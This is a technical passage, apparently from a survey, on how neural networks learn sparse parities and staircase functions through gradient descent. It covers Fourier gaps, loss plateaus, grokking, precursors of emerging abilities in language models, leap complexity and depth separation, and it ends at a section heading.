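Barak and colleagues define this difference for any function and call it the Fourier gap. A function has a Fourier gap of $\gamma$ at $S$ if its coefficient on every set formed by removing one bit from $S$ is larger in absolute value, by at least $\gamma$, than its coefficient on every set formed by adding one bit. In the example, majority has a gap of 3/8 − 1/8 = 1/4. If the relevant function for a unit's gradient has a gap of $\gamma$, and an estimate of the gradient is accurate to within $\gamma/2$ at every coordinate, then the estimate's $k$ largest entries in absolute value correspond exactly to the bits in $S$.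 An estimate this accurate takes on the order of $(\log n)/\gamma^2$ examples.

Majority's gap shrinks like $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so identifying $S$ from the gradient takes on the order of $n^{k-1}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. With $n = 51$ and $k = 4$, the coefficients have absolute values of about 0.0023 on three bits and 0.00015 on five. The gradient contains half of each, so the difference to detect is about 0.001, which takes on the order of a million examples. Exhaustive search could identify the set from about 18. If $S$ were drawn at random from all subsets of the 51 bits, the typical signal would be only about 2 parts in 100 million of the derivative's size, so sparsity makes the problem far easier for gradient descent.

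The example works only for even $k$. Flipping every input bit flips the majority, so majority has no correlation with any parity of an even number of bits. When $k$ is odd, both $k-1$ and $k+1$ are even, so the gradient of this unit is zero for every weight. Adding a bias to the unit breaks the symmetry, which is why the networks in the experiments needed biases.

### From one unit to a trained network

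To turn the gap into a full training result, Barak and colleagues start a ReLU network with random weights of +1 or −1. Random signs change the signs of the gradient coordinates but not their sizes. In some units, all $k$ relevant weights happen to start with the same suitable sign, and a gradient step then moves them together. A width of order $2^k k$, up to a logarithmic factor, provides enough of these units. The training schedule erases the starting weights in the first step, leaving only the gradient in the hidden layer. Barak and colleagues then freeze the hidden layer and train the output weights. This problem is convex, so it has no bad local minima.

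The theorem requires an even $k$, an odd $n$ and batches of order $n^k$, which are large enough for a single step to identify $S$. It proves that the initial gradient contains enough information to find $S$, but it doesn't describe the experiments, where training found $S$ over thousands of noisy steps with batches as small as 1. The proof also needs far more input bits than the experiments used, with more than 32,768 required even for $k = 2$.

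The evidence for other starting weights is numerical. For $n = 15$, Barak and colleagues computed the gradients exactly over all 32,768 inputs. Uniform and Gaussian starting weights gave gaps comparable to majority's in a substantial share of draws. This calculation used a weaker definition of the gap, which compares the largest relevant coordinate with the largest irrelevant one. A gap of this kind guarantees finding only one relevant bit at a time. Shoshani and Shamir's bound for Gaussian weights does not conflict with these gaps, because it is exponentially small in $k$ and is vacuous when $k$ is 4 or less.

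Barak and colleagues also computed the gap during training for a single sine unit. It started somewhat below majority's value and then grew. This growth would make later steps more informative than the first, but their theory uses only the gradient at the starting weights and doesn't predict it.

Later layers can also create a signal that an earlier layer would lack if trained alone. Suppose every hidden unit squares its input. For a first-layer weight trained without the layers above, the derivative is a polynomial of degree 2 in the input bits, so it has zero correlation with a parity of four bits. In a network with two such layers, the chain rule multiplies this derivative by another polynomial of degree 2, and the product can contain the four-bit parity. Barak and colleagues trained such networks on up to 30 input bits, with only two units in the first hidden layer and one in the second.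 All ten runs for each size learned parities of up to four bits within 20,000 steps. The networks failed to learn five-bit parities, which they cannot represent.

### Evidence against random search

A random search would also produce a flat loss curve followed by a sudden drop. SGD might be wandering among weight settings until it happens on one that works. This possibility matters for the comparison between path and volume because Guess and Check, the method behind the volume hypothesis, is a random search.

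The running times are hard to reconcile with a random search over whole networks. Barak and colleagues estimate that the probability that a randomly initialized network correlates substantially with a sparse parity is exponentially small in $n$, because the irrelevant bits dominate its output, so such a search would take exponentially many attempts. But the measured times grew only as a power of $n$, with an exponent that depended on $k$.

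A random search over the $k$-bit sets would have the right scaling, but it would sometimes succeed early by luck. If every attempt has the same chance of success, about 7 percent of searches finish within a tenth of the median time, or about 67,000 in a million. Barak and colleagues did a million training runs and saw no successes near the start.

A search followed by a fixed delay would also have no early successes, so this result alone doesn't rule out a search. They therefore trained repeatedly from the same starting weights with different random examples. The loss curves and convergence times were similar across these repetitions but varied widely between different starting weights. If random batches drove the search, changing the batches should have affected the results about as much as changing the starting weights.

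The scaling at larger sizes is also evidence against exhaustive search. The exponent in the power law worsened as $n$ grew, whereas the time needed to check every set would keep the same exponent. Barak and colleagues suggest that the weights drift while the signal is still weak, so later gradients no longer estimate the initial one. A learner could avoid this by keeping its initial weights until it had seen enough examples, but ordinary SGD keeps updating them. The worsening exponent also weakens the positive result, because near-optimal scaling with a constant learning rate holds only for small instances.

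Finally, the search could happen across hidden units, with each unit acting as a separate lottery ticket. Doubling the width would then roughly halve the waiting time. Barak and colleagues varied the width from 1 to 3 million units for $k = 3$ and $n$ = 30, 40 and 50, with 1,000 runs in each setting. Convergence times stopped improving at large widths. Extra units mainly made very slow runs rarer, although under other training methods they can also reduce the number of samples or the total computation needed.

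These results show that training on small instances is not a memoryless search. Chance still plays a large role, because the random starting weights largely determine how long a run takes.

### Why accuracy stays flat while the weights move

Barak and colleagues describe the plateau exactly for a simplified PolyNet. They divide the $n$ bits into $k$ blocks of $n' = n/k$ bits and assume that each block contains exactly one relevant bit. The network computes a weighted sum of the bits in each block and multiplies the $k$ sums.

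With the correlation loss, the population gradient for every irrelevant weight is zero, so those weights stay where they started. The gradient for a relevant weight is minus the product of the relevant weights in the other blocks. If all weights start at 1, the relevant weights remain equal to each other, and their common value $v$ follows

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^{k-1}.$$

This describes gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. For $k = 3$, the solution is $v = 1/(1-t)$. It equals 2 at $t = 0.5$ and 10 at $t = 0.9$, and it grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1.

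Accuracy depends on how $v$ compares with the combined contribution of the irrelevant weights to each sum, which has a typical size of about $\sqrt{n'}$. With 10,000 bits per block, that is about 100, so a relevant weight of 2 or even 10 has little effect on the sign of the output. The relevant weights grow throughout training, but accuracy stays near chance for the first 97 percent of it. Accuracy reaches 51 percent when $v$ is about 35, at time 0.97, and 99 percent at about time 0.996.

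For $k \geq 3$, the error is at least 49 percent for a fraction $1 - O\big((n')^{1-k/2}\big)$ of the training time, and this fraction approaches 1 as the blocks get larger. For random starting weights, the theorem assumes that the product of the relevant weights is positive, which has probability 1/2.

The theorem is about accuracy. The correlation loss in this network equals $-v^k$, so it falls from the beginning, and a plot of it would show the progress. The result also depends on large blocks. With $n = 30$ and $k = 3$, the same calculation gives an accuracy of about 56 percent almost immediately, so the theorem alone can't explain the plateaus in experiments of that size. For actual SGD on this network, Barak and colleagues prove convergence at any batch size, but their bound on the number of steps is of order $(n')^{2k-1}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is well above $n^k$ for large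 $n$.

Whether progress is hidden behind a plateau depends partly on the architecture. In networks with 1,000 hidden units that compute $k$th powers, the error fell steadily from the start, and faster with larger widths and batches. ReLU networks had sharp transitions at every batch size tested.

### Progress measures

A progress measure is useful when it tracks improvement that accuracy misses. Barak and colleagues define the term broadly, as any function of the training state that helps predict how much longer training will take. By this definition, the number of sets tried is a progress measure even for a program that tries all sets in a fixed order. Finding a progress measure therefore rules out memoryless search but does not identify the mechanism.

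The Fourier gap and the sizes of the relevant weights are more informative measures because they track the mechanism itself. Computing either one requires knowing $S$, and computing the Fourier gap exactly also takes a pass over all $2^n$ inputs. In the experiments, the loss began to fall only once the relevant weights had grown larger than all the irrelevant ones.

For a measure that works without knowing $S$, Barak and colleagues used the largest change in any weight since the start of training,

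$$\rho_t = \max_i |w_{t,i} - w_{0,i}|.$$

Each weight behaves roughly like a random walk. Sampling noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per step moves it by about $\sigma\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ steps, while a consistent gradient of size $\beta$ moves it by $\beta t$. If $\beta = \sigma/1000$, the noise is ten times larger than the drift after 10,000 steps. They are equal after a million steps, and the drift is twice as large as the noise after four million. A relevant weight has the larger drift, so it eventually becomes the largest weight.

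In the experiments, $\rho_t$ rose during the plateau, clearly unlike in training on random labels, where the weights drift only through noise. This rise was evidence that something was accumulating, but Barak and colleagues observed it on a task where they already knew the network would succeed. They did not analyze how $\rho_t$ evolves or test how accurately it predicts when the plateau will end.

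### Delayed generalization on small data sets

In another set of experiments, Barak and colleagues trained a network of 100 ReLU units repeatedly on a fixed sample of $m$ examples, with $m$ much smaller than $n^k$. They used batches of 32 and varied $m$ and the weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step.

With enough examples, training and test accuracy improved together. With somewhat fewer, the network first fit the training set while remaining near chance on new inputs, and improved on those only much later. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. With too few examples, the network never learned the parity.

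More weight decay let the network generalize from smaller samples, but too much of it stopped training altogether. One likely reason it helps is that the hinge loss has zero gradient on an example once the network classifies it by a wide enough margin. Without weight decay, a network that had memorized the whole sample by that margin would stop changing. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, which reduces the margins until the gradient is nonzero again. The network can then move from a memorizing solution to the parity, perhaps through competition between subnetworks that compute different rules.

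In these runs, training first reached one solution that fit the sample and later ended with another. Flat test accuracy could therefore mean that the network has not yet found any solution, as in online training, or that it has found one that fits the sample but is wrong on other data, as happened here.

### Internal signals in language models

Language models also gain some abilities abruptly, and researchers have looked for internal changes that precede these jumps. The comparison with parity is loose, because a language model learns many things at once and nobody knows the equivalent of $S$.

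In language models, averaging the loss over examples can hide progress. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that sudden improvements occur throughout training but don't show in the total loss. Their method splits changes in the loss by direction in weight space and groups examples whose losses change together. On arithmetic and English text, the groups corresponded to recognizable skills. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports transitions in vocabulary statistics that ordinary loss curves don't show. Splitting up the examples would not help with a single parity, because the network is near chance on all of them.

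A model's hidden layers may also distinguish two cases before its output layer uses the distinction. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) finds such a period during language model training. In 31-million-parameter models, changing only the output layer's learning rate changed when a distinction appeared in the outputs, but the final losses stayed within 0.06 nats of each other. A classifier trained on the hidden states can therefore detect information early, but used alone it overestimates what the model will express at that stage.

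An internal change that comes before an ability may have little to do with it. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) tracked RankMe, a measure of how many dimensions the hidden states effectively occupy, in transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters. RankMe fell and recovered early in training. For addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, the low point always came before the model reached 50 percent accuracy. But this order was almost guaranteed, because the fall happened within the first 1,000 steps for every task, while these harder tasks usually took thousands of steps to learn.

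The results on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training, show the problem more clearly. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, RankMe on a logical deduction task fell to its lowest point at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was still zero at step 10,000 and reached 50 percent only at step 143,000. Billa counts this as a precursor with a lead of about 49,000 steps. The 410-million-parameter model had the same early fall and recovery, but its accuracy peaked at 28 percent and then dropped to 4 percent, so the signal did not distinguish the two outcomes.

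A stricter test is to forecast when an ability will appear, and to include runs in which it never does. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this for induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Induction depends on an attention head (a component that moves information between positions) that looks at the previous token. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed and recorded when this previous-token head formed. It formed a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, about 15 percent of the training time up to that point. The runs developed the head in almost the same order as they acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977).

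A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Forecasts that used a 300-step window fixed in advance were correct in all 10 new runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language.

Howe also found two cases where the forecast fails. In a language where looking at the previous token was useful in itself, the head formed in all ten runs that Howe had designed to prevent induction. Requiring the head and an early sign of induction together removed these false alarms. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the time between the head and induction, so a fixed delay of 975 steps no longer worked. Across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84 percent of the way to induction, and a forecast based on this proportion held in five more runs at another learning rate.

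This is the closest parallel to parity among these studies, because the forecast tracks a part that the finished mechanism needs. However, the forecast requires knowing that part beforehand, and the evidence covers only one ability in small models, in a single-author preprint. Neither Howe nor Billa tested Fourier gaps or $\rho_t$ on language models. In the public Pythia models that Howe examined, the previous-token head also appeared first, but all five model series acquired induction after about the same amount of training data, so Howe could not determine from them whether the signal predicts differences between runs.

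Random initialization does matter for other abilities. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten random initializations of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models improved sharply when they learned the attention patterns a task needs, and whether and when this happened varied with the initialization. This resembles the wide spread in convergence times for parity, although the study does not trace the variation to differences in the initial gradients.

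The order of learning appears more regular than its timing. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) finds that models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters acquire a set of tasks in a fairly consistent order, even across model families and training data. Similarities between the models' internal representations of different tasks also helped predict the learning curves of composite tasks left out of the fit. The paper proposes that complex skills build on simpler ones. A single sparse parity does not allow this, because none of its smaller parts correlates with the label.

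## Staircase functions: targets learned one variable at a time

In a staircase function, such as $z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3$, each parity adds one variable to the parity before it. Gradient descent can use the smaller parities to find the remaining variables. This is why, in the 2022 paper by Abbe and colleagues, a number of examples proportional to $n$ is enough to learn this function but not the product $z_1z_2z_3$ alone. An exhaustive search would take longer for the staircase, because the order of its variables matters. With $n = 100$, it would have to check 970,200 ordered triples instead of 161,700 sets of three bits.

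*The staircase property* (2021), by Abbe and four co-authors, introduced staircase functions. According to the 2022 paper, that work showed that deep, sparsely connected networks can learn these functions with an unusual gradient-based algorithm, but it did not show which functions cannot be learned this way.

### Linear methods cannot use the lower steps

A linear method fixes its features in advance and fits only the weights on them. Kernel methods work this way, and so does a network whose hidden layer stays at its starting values. Any such method needs on the order of $n^3$ examples, whether the target is the staircase or the bare product.

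With $q$ features and $m$ examples, a linear method can output only functions from a space of dimension at most $\min(m,q)$, and the labels don't affect which space this is. The $\binom{n}{3}$ parities over three bits are uncorrelated, so the space captures, on average, at most a fraction $\min(m,q)/\binom{n}{3}$ of each parity's squared norm. For $n = 100$, capturing half of the cubic term's squared norm on average takes at least 80,850 examples and at least 80,850 features. The terms $z_1$ and $z_1z_2$ don't lower these numbers, because the features cannot change in response to them.

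### How one weight's growth starts the next

In a network that trains its hidden layer, the features do change. Consider one hidden unit with output weight 1 and activation function $\phi$. Let $u_1, u_2, u_3$ be its weights on the relevant bits, and ignore its other weights for now. While the network's output is still close to zero, gradient flow on the squared loss changes $u_i$ at a rate proportional to

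$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(z)\,z_i\,\phi'(s)\big], \qquad s = u_1z_1+u_2z_2+u_3z_3,$$

where $h$ is the target. To keep constants out of the formulas, suppose that the derivatives of $\phi$ at zero all equal 1. For small weights, $\phi'(s)$ is then about $1 + s + s^2/2$.

Multiplying the staircase by $z_1$ gives $1 + z_2 + z_2z_3$. The constant 1 survives the averaging, so $u_1$ grows at rate 1 from the start. Multiplying by $z_2$ gives $z_1z_2 + z_1 + z_1z_3$, which has no constant term, so $u_2$ has no gradient as long as all weights are zero. Once $u_1$ has grown, the term $z_1$ correlates with $u_1z_1$ in $s$, and $u_2$ grows at rate $u_1$. Multiplying by $z_3$ gives $z_1z_3 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2$. Here the term $z_1z_2$ needs a matching $u_1u_2z_1z_2$, which appears only in $s^2/2$, so $u_3$ grows at rate $u_1u_2$. To leading order,

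$$\frac{du_1}{dt}=1,\quad \frac{du_2}{dt}=u_1,\quad \frac{du_3}{dt}=u_1u_2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u_1=t,\quad u_2=\frac{t^2}{2},\quad u_3=\frac{t^4}{8}.$$

| Training time $t$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0000125 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.0032 |

Abbe and colleagues prove that these are the leading terms for short training times. In a longer staircase, the fourth weight would grow as $t^8$.

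Multiplying the bare product by $z_1$ leaves $z_2z_3$, so $u_1$ grows at rate $u_2u_3$, and the other two weights follow the same pattern. If all three start at zero, they never move. If they start at $1/\sqrt{n}$, each has an initial rate of $1/n$. For $n = 10{,}000$, the weights start at 0.01 and grow at a rate of 0.0001, compared with a rate of 1 for the weight on $z_1$ in the staircase. The three weights stay equal and follow $1/(\sqrt{n}-t)$, the same kind of curve as in the simplified PolyNet, so they become large only after a training time of about $\sqrt{n}$, which is 100 in this example.

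### The merged-staircase property

The same reasoning applies to functions that are not simple chains. List the parities with nonzero coefficients in the target as sets $S_1, S_2, \dots$ of variables. The function has the merged-staircase property if some order of the list satisfies

$$\Big|\,S_i \setminus \bigcup_{j<i} S_j\Big| \le 1 \quad\text{for every } i,$$

so that each parity contains at most one variable that none of the earlier ones contained. The staircase is "merged" because a parity can take its old variables from several earlier parities. Abbe and colleagues give these examples:

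| Function | New variables at each step, in the best order | Merged staircase? |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3$ | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |
| $z_1+z_1z_2+z_2z_3+z_3z_4$ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Yes |
| $z_1+z_2+z_3+z_4+z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | Yes |
| $z_1+z_1z_2+z_3z_4$ | 1, 1, 2 | No |
| $z_1+z_1z_2z_3+z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 1, 2, 1 | No |
| $z_1z_2z_3$ | 3 | No |

The number of new bits in a parity matters more than its total number of bits. In $z_1+z_2+z_3+z_4+z_1z_2z_3z_4$, the single-bit terms introduce all four variables, so the four-bit product adds no new ones. But $z_1+z_1z_2+z_3z_4$ fails the staircase condition, even though no parity in it has more than two bits, because $z_3$ and $z_4$ occur only together.

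### A limit that does not contain n

To prove that the property determines what a network can learn from so few examples, Abbe and colleagues replace the training process with a simpler one that doesn't involve $n$. They consider a two-layer network that averages the outputs of $r$ hidden units and learns by online SGD on the squared loss. The number of relevant bits $k$ stays fixed as $n$ grows.

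Each hidden unit receives a weighted sum of the $k$ relevant bits plus a weighted sum of the other $n-k$ bits. The second sum combines many independent random signs with small weights, so it behaves like Gaussian noise whose size depends only on the length of the vector of irrelevant weights. So $k+2$ numbers describe a unit: its $k$ relevant weights, this length and its output weight. Starting weights are about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, so in the limit of large $n$, the relevant weights start at zero while the starting length stays constant.

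The approximation is good when $n$ and $r$ are large and the step size $\eta$ is small compared with $B/n$, where $B$ is the batch size. Reaching training time $t$ takes $t/\eta$ steps of $B$ examples each, so a fixed training time requires a number of examples proportional to $n$. In this training regime, a network can therefore learn a function from that many examples exactly when the limiting process can reach arbitrarily small error. In a simulation with a four-step staircase, 100 input bits, 100 hidden units and batches of 150, the limit closely matched the average of ten SGD runs. The network learned the parities in order of length.

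The argument that the property is necessary starts with the largest set of parities that can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. Every other parity contains at least two variables that do not appear in this set. The gradient for the weight of any missing variable always includes the weight of some missing variable as a factor. These weights all start at zero, so they stay there whatever the learning rates or activation function.

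For $z_1+z_1z_2z_3$, the gradients for $u_2$ and $u_3$ are both proportional to $u_1(u_2+u_3)$ to leading order. Growth in $u_1$ doesn't make these gradients larger, because $u_2+u_3$ is zero. The mean squared error never drops below 1, the squared coefficient of the missing term $z_1z_2z_3$. A network that always outputs 0 has an error of 2.

In a real network, the relevant weights start near zero but not exactly at zero, so SGD eventually escapes. Abbe and colleagues simulated this for $z_1+z_1z_2z_3+z_1z_2z_3z_4$ and $z_1+z_1z_2z_3z_4$, using the same settings as in the four-step experiment. SGD escaped after roughly $n^2$ examples for the first function and $n^{2.7}$ for the second, or about 10,000 and 250,000 for $n = 100$. The theorem rules out learning from a number of examples proportional to $n$, but it doesn't rule out learning from more.

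### Symmetric exceptions

The network still fails to learn some functions with the merged-staircase property. One is $z_1+z_2+z_1z_3+z_2z_4$, which stays the same if we swap $z_1$ with $z_2$ and $z_3$ with $z_4$. In the limiting process, all relevant weights start at zero and the gradients preserve this symmetry, so every unit keeps $u_1=u_2$ and $u_3=u_4$. The network must then give the products $z_1z_3$, $z_1z_4$, $z_2z_3$ and $z_2z_4$ the same coefficient. The correct coefficients are 1 for $z_1z_3$ and $z_2z_4$ and 0 for the other two, so a shared coefficient of ½ minimizes the error. Even then, the error is at least 1, a quarter of the target's mean square.

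The network can learn some symmetric functions, such as $z_1+z_2$, but $z_1+z_2+z_3+z_1z_2z_3$ is harder. This function depends only on the sum of the three bits, so units with equal weights could represent it, yet in a simulation the network's error stayed well above zero. Changing the coefficients of $z_2$ and $z_3$ to 0.99 and 1.01 was enough for the network to learn the modified function.

Abbe and colleagues prove that, for any list of parities with the merged-staircase property, the network can learn the function for almost every choice of coefficients, meaning that coefficients drawn from a continuous distribution give an exception with probability zero. They don't prove that every exception comes from a symmetry. The constant in front of $n$ also depends on the function, so a nearly symmetric target could still take very long to learn.

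Simple staircases such as $z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3$ have no exceptions, and the proof for them shows how the network fits the target after finding the variables. Training updates the hidden layer first, then the output layer. The hidden weights start at zero, and only the output weights are random. A unit with output weight $a$ ends the first phase with hidden weights $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ proportional to $a$, $a^2$ and $a^4$. Its correlation with $z_1z_3$ is then proportional to $a^5$, its correlation with $z_1z_2z_3$ to $a^7$, and so on.

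The eight parities on three bits, including the constant, correspond to the eight powers from $a^0$ to $a^7$. No power is a weighted sum of the others, so enough units with different values of $a$ can be combined into any function of the three bits. Finding the combination is a convex problem. The proof for general merged staircases is less natural because it uses the activation function $(1+x)^L$ with $L = 2^{8k}$, a polynomial of degree almost 17 million for three bits. The simulations used an ordinary sigmoid instead.

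### Leap: the cost of missing steps

In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) extended the analysis to functions with missing steps. They order a function's parities so that the largest number of new variables introduced by any one parity is as small as possible, and call that number the function's leap. Merged staircases have leap 1. For example, $z_1+z_1z_2+z_3z_4$ and $z_1+z_1z_2z_3+z_1z_2z_3z_4$ have leap 2, and $z_1z_2z_3$ has leap 3.

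Their conjecture is that the total time to learn a function of a fixed number of bits grows as

$$n^{\max(\text{leap},\,2)},$$

up to logarithmic factors. It applies to fully connected networks with rotationally symmetric starting weights, trained by online SGD on the squared loss, and it again leaves out a measure-zero set of coefficients. The number of online steps is smaller by a factor of $n$, or $n^{\max(\text{leap}-1,\,1)}$, because every step computes a gradient with $n$ coordinates for each hidden unit. With one example per step, this is also the number of examples. For $n = 100$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the conjecture gives:

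| Leap | Steps, and examples | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | $n = 100$ | $n^2 = 10{,}000$ |
| 3 | $n^2 = 10{,}000$ | $n^3 = 1$ million |
| 4 | $n^3 = 1$ million | $n^4 = 100$ million |

A rough calculation explains the step counts. Let $\tau$ be the training time the weights would need without sampling noise. Then $T$ steps of size $\eta$ must satisfy $\eta T \ge \tau$. Meanwhile, noise moves each weight by about $\eta\sqrt{T}$, and this must stay below the starting size $1/\sqrt{n}$, or it would swamp the signal. Together, the two conditions require

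$$T \;\ge\; n\,\tau^2 .$$

For a merged staircase, $\tau$ is a constant, so $T$ is proportional to $n$. For a parity of $k \ge 3$ bits, the weights start at $v = 1/\sqrt{n}$ and grow at rate $v^{k-1}$, so $\tau$ is of order $n^{k/2-1}$ and $T$ is of order $n^{k-1}$. For two bits, the weights grow exponentially and $\tau$ is of order $\log n$, which is why a target of leap 2 takes hardly longer to learn than one of leap 1.

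In the simulations with $n = 100$, escaping took more examples than this. The function with leap 2 needed about $100n$ rather than $n$, and the one with leap 3 about $25n^2$ rather than $n^2$. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, because we can't tell a larger exponent from a constant factor using a single value of $n$.

Adding intermediate terms to a target can greatly reduce the number of training steps needed to learn it. A parity of eight bits has leap 8 and should take about $n^7$ steps. Adding the term $z_1z_2z_3z_4$ reduces the leap to 4 and the number of steps to about $n^3$, and a full staircase up to the same parity takes about $n$ steps. A linear method needs on the order of $n^8$ examples for each of these targets. When a target lacks the intermediate terms, a curriculum can sometimes supply them through the training data.

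### What the 2023 paper proved

The theorem that Abbe and colleagues prove is narrower than the full conjecture, which covers binary inputs and standard training. It assumes independent Gaussian inputs, and the proof is complete only for sums of nested products that add at least two new variables at each step, such as $z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3z_4z_5$. For these targets, a two-layer network with a suitable smooth activation function finds the relevant variables in about $n^{\text{leap}-1}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. Fitting the output weights then takes a number of steps that does not grow with $n$.

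The proof also uses a modified training procedure. The output weights start very small, and SGD updates only the hidden weights first, then only the output weights. The biases stay fixed throughout. During the first phase, the output cannot fit the target, so the error keeps increasing the hidden weights even after they single out the relevant variables. To limit this growth, the algorithm caps the large weights and rescales the small ones to a fixed overall norm after every step. The paper's experiments train both layers together without these corrections and still succeed.

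Abbe and colleagues prove that any correlational statistical query algorithm needs on the order of $n^{\text{leap}}$ queries for binary inputs, the same scaling as the conjectured total time for leaps of 2 or more. For Gaussian inputs, they prove a lower bound of only $n^{\text{leap}/2}$. These bounds don't strictly apply to online SGD, which uses individual examples. They also don't rule out faster methods that use more than correlations. The paper cites a specialized algorithm that learns Gaussian polynomials of this type from roughly $n$ examples in about $n^3$ time, whatever their leap. The conjecture covers only SGD with fresh examples and the squared loss, and other losses or repeated use of the same examples can reduce the time needed.

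### Repeated plateaus and drops

For a function with several leaps, the loss falls in steps. For example, if the target is a sum of four parities with coefficients of 1 and the network learns them one at a time, the mean squared error starts at 4 and falls to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0. Between drops, training stays close to a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero even though the loss would decrease in some directions. Researchers therefore call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

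Abbe and colleagues demonstrated it with a 14-bit target,

$$z_1 + z_1z_2\cdots z_5 + z_1z_2\cdots z_9 + z_1z_2\cdots z_{14},$$

with $n = 100$ and 300 hidden units. The successive steps introduce 1, 4, 4 and 5 new variables. The network learned $z_1$ in roughly $n$ steps, the five-bit and nine-bit parities in roughly $n^3$ steps each, and the full product in roughly $n^4$. In deeper networks trained on $z_1+z_1z_2z_3+z_1z_2z_3z_4z_5z_6$, the plateaus became more pronounced as $n$ rose from 50 to 400. In another experiment, the first layer's weights showed the network picking up the relevant variables group by group.

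Each plateau resembles the one for a single sparse parity, except that the network has already learned some of the variables. For a single product of $k$ variables, Abbe and colleagues also prove that a small network's hidden layer is of little use for predicting the target during most of the search. Suppose training of the hidden layer stops more than a logarithmic factor short of the time needed to learn the product. Each weight has then moved by less than its starting size of $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the network has at most on the order of $\log n$ hidden units, even the best output weights leave an error of at least $1-\log(n)/n^k$ times the target's mean square. The flat loss is therefore due at least partly to the hidden layer, not just to an output layer that fails to use it.

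The theory explains the total length of the plateaus better than their individual lengths. With the constant step size in the main theorem, the largest leap also slows down the smaller ones. The proof gives about $n^{\text{leap}-1}$ steps for each plateau only when the leaps increase and the step size changes during training. In the 14-bit experiment, SGD achieved this scaling with a constant step size, and the paper does not explain why.

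After finding the variables, a network must still learn how the target depends on them. In one experiment with $z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3$ and Gaussian inputs, a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units quickly found the three variables but then had trouble fitting the function. A five-layer network found a better fit sooner, even though two layers can easily represent this target.

### Longer staircases and deeper networks

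All of these results keep the number of relevant bits, $k$, fixed. The proof methods in the 2022 paper give a bound on the number of examples that grows like $e^{e^k}$, which is already about 500 million at $k = 3$.

The definition itself also becomes too broad when $k$ grows with $n$. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) gives an example function that contains all $n$ single bits plus the parity of an unknown half of them. The single bits introduce every variable, so the function is a merged staircase. But they give no information about which half the parity uses, and finding that half is as hard as learning a large random parity.

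Ren and colleagues therefore limit how many earlier parities a new one can combine. In a hierarchical staircase function, every parity is a product of at most $D$ factors, each of which is either a single bit or a parity from an earlier level. This allows the number of bits to double at every level. With $n = 8$ and $D = 2$, one such function is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\left[\frac{x_1x_2+x_3x_4+x_5x_6+x_7x_8}{2}+\frac{x_1x_2x_3x_4+x_5x_6x_7x_8}{\sqrt2}+x_1x_2\cdots x_8\right].$$

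It reaches the parity of all the bits in three levels, and for general $n$ this takes $\log_2 n$ levels. The paper calls functions of this form deep quadratic functions.

A network with one more layer than the staircase has levels can learn the function efficiently. Each layer forms all products of up to $D$ of its inputs, which are the original bits and the products kept by the previous layer. Training fits one coefficient at a time on fresh examples, sets small coefficients to zero and passes the remaining products to the next layer. If two products equal the same parity, the one fitted first gets the whole coefficient and the other stays at zero. For $n = 1{,}024$, a layer has about 2.1 million candidate products to test, compared with $2^{1024}$ possible parities.

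This network has the search through products built into its architecture and is trained by layerwise coordinate descent. The result shows that the lower steps contain enough information to learn very long parities in polynomial time, but Ren and colleagues leave to future work whether an ordinary deep network trained by SGD would use those steps.

They also prove a lower bound for shallow networks. Suppose a network has constant depth, polynomial width and smooth enough activation functions, and no layer can stretch a vector by more than a tiny power of $n$. Then the network is close to a polynomial of degree far below $\sqrt{n}$. At least a third of a deep quadratic function's mean square comes from parities of $\sqrt{n}$ bits or more, so the network's root-mean-square error is at least ¼ once $n$ is large enough. No training method could avoid this error, because no choice of weights within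 these limits represents the function more accurately.

The separation depends on the limit on stretching. A single unit that computes the cosine of $\tfrac{\pi}{2}(k - \sum x_i)$ outputs the parity of $k$ bits exactly, because each −1 adds $\pi$ to the angle. One hidden layer with $n-1$ such units could therefore compute any deep quadratic function, but it would stretch some vectors by at least $\tfrac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{n}$. A deep network of the same units needs a factor of only about 5 per layer. For two hidden layers, the theorem applies only to factors below $n^{1/4096}$, which exceeds 2 only when $n$ is greater than $2^{4096}$. The separation is therefore asymptotic in $n$ and requires tight control of the weights, so it gives no depth requirement for networks of practical size.

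## Width, loss function and data reuse: what changes the cost of finding a sparse target

Most estimates of the resources needed to learn parities and staircases assume online SGD on a loss such as the squared loss. Each example then contributes to a single gradient, and the label enters that gradient only through a correlation. Other training procedures drop one or both of these conditions. For a parity, they can trade off data, network size and computation against one another. For some targets with more than two label values, they need far fewer resources.

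### Trading examples for width

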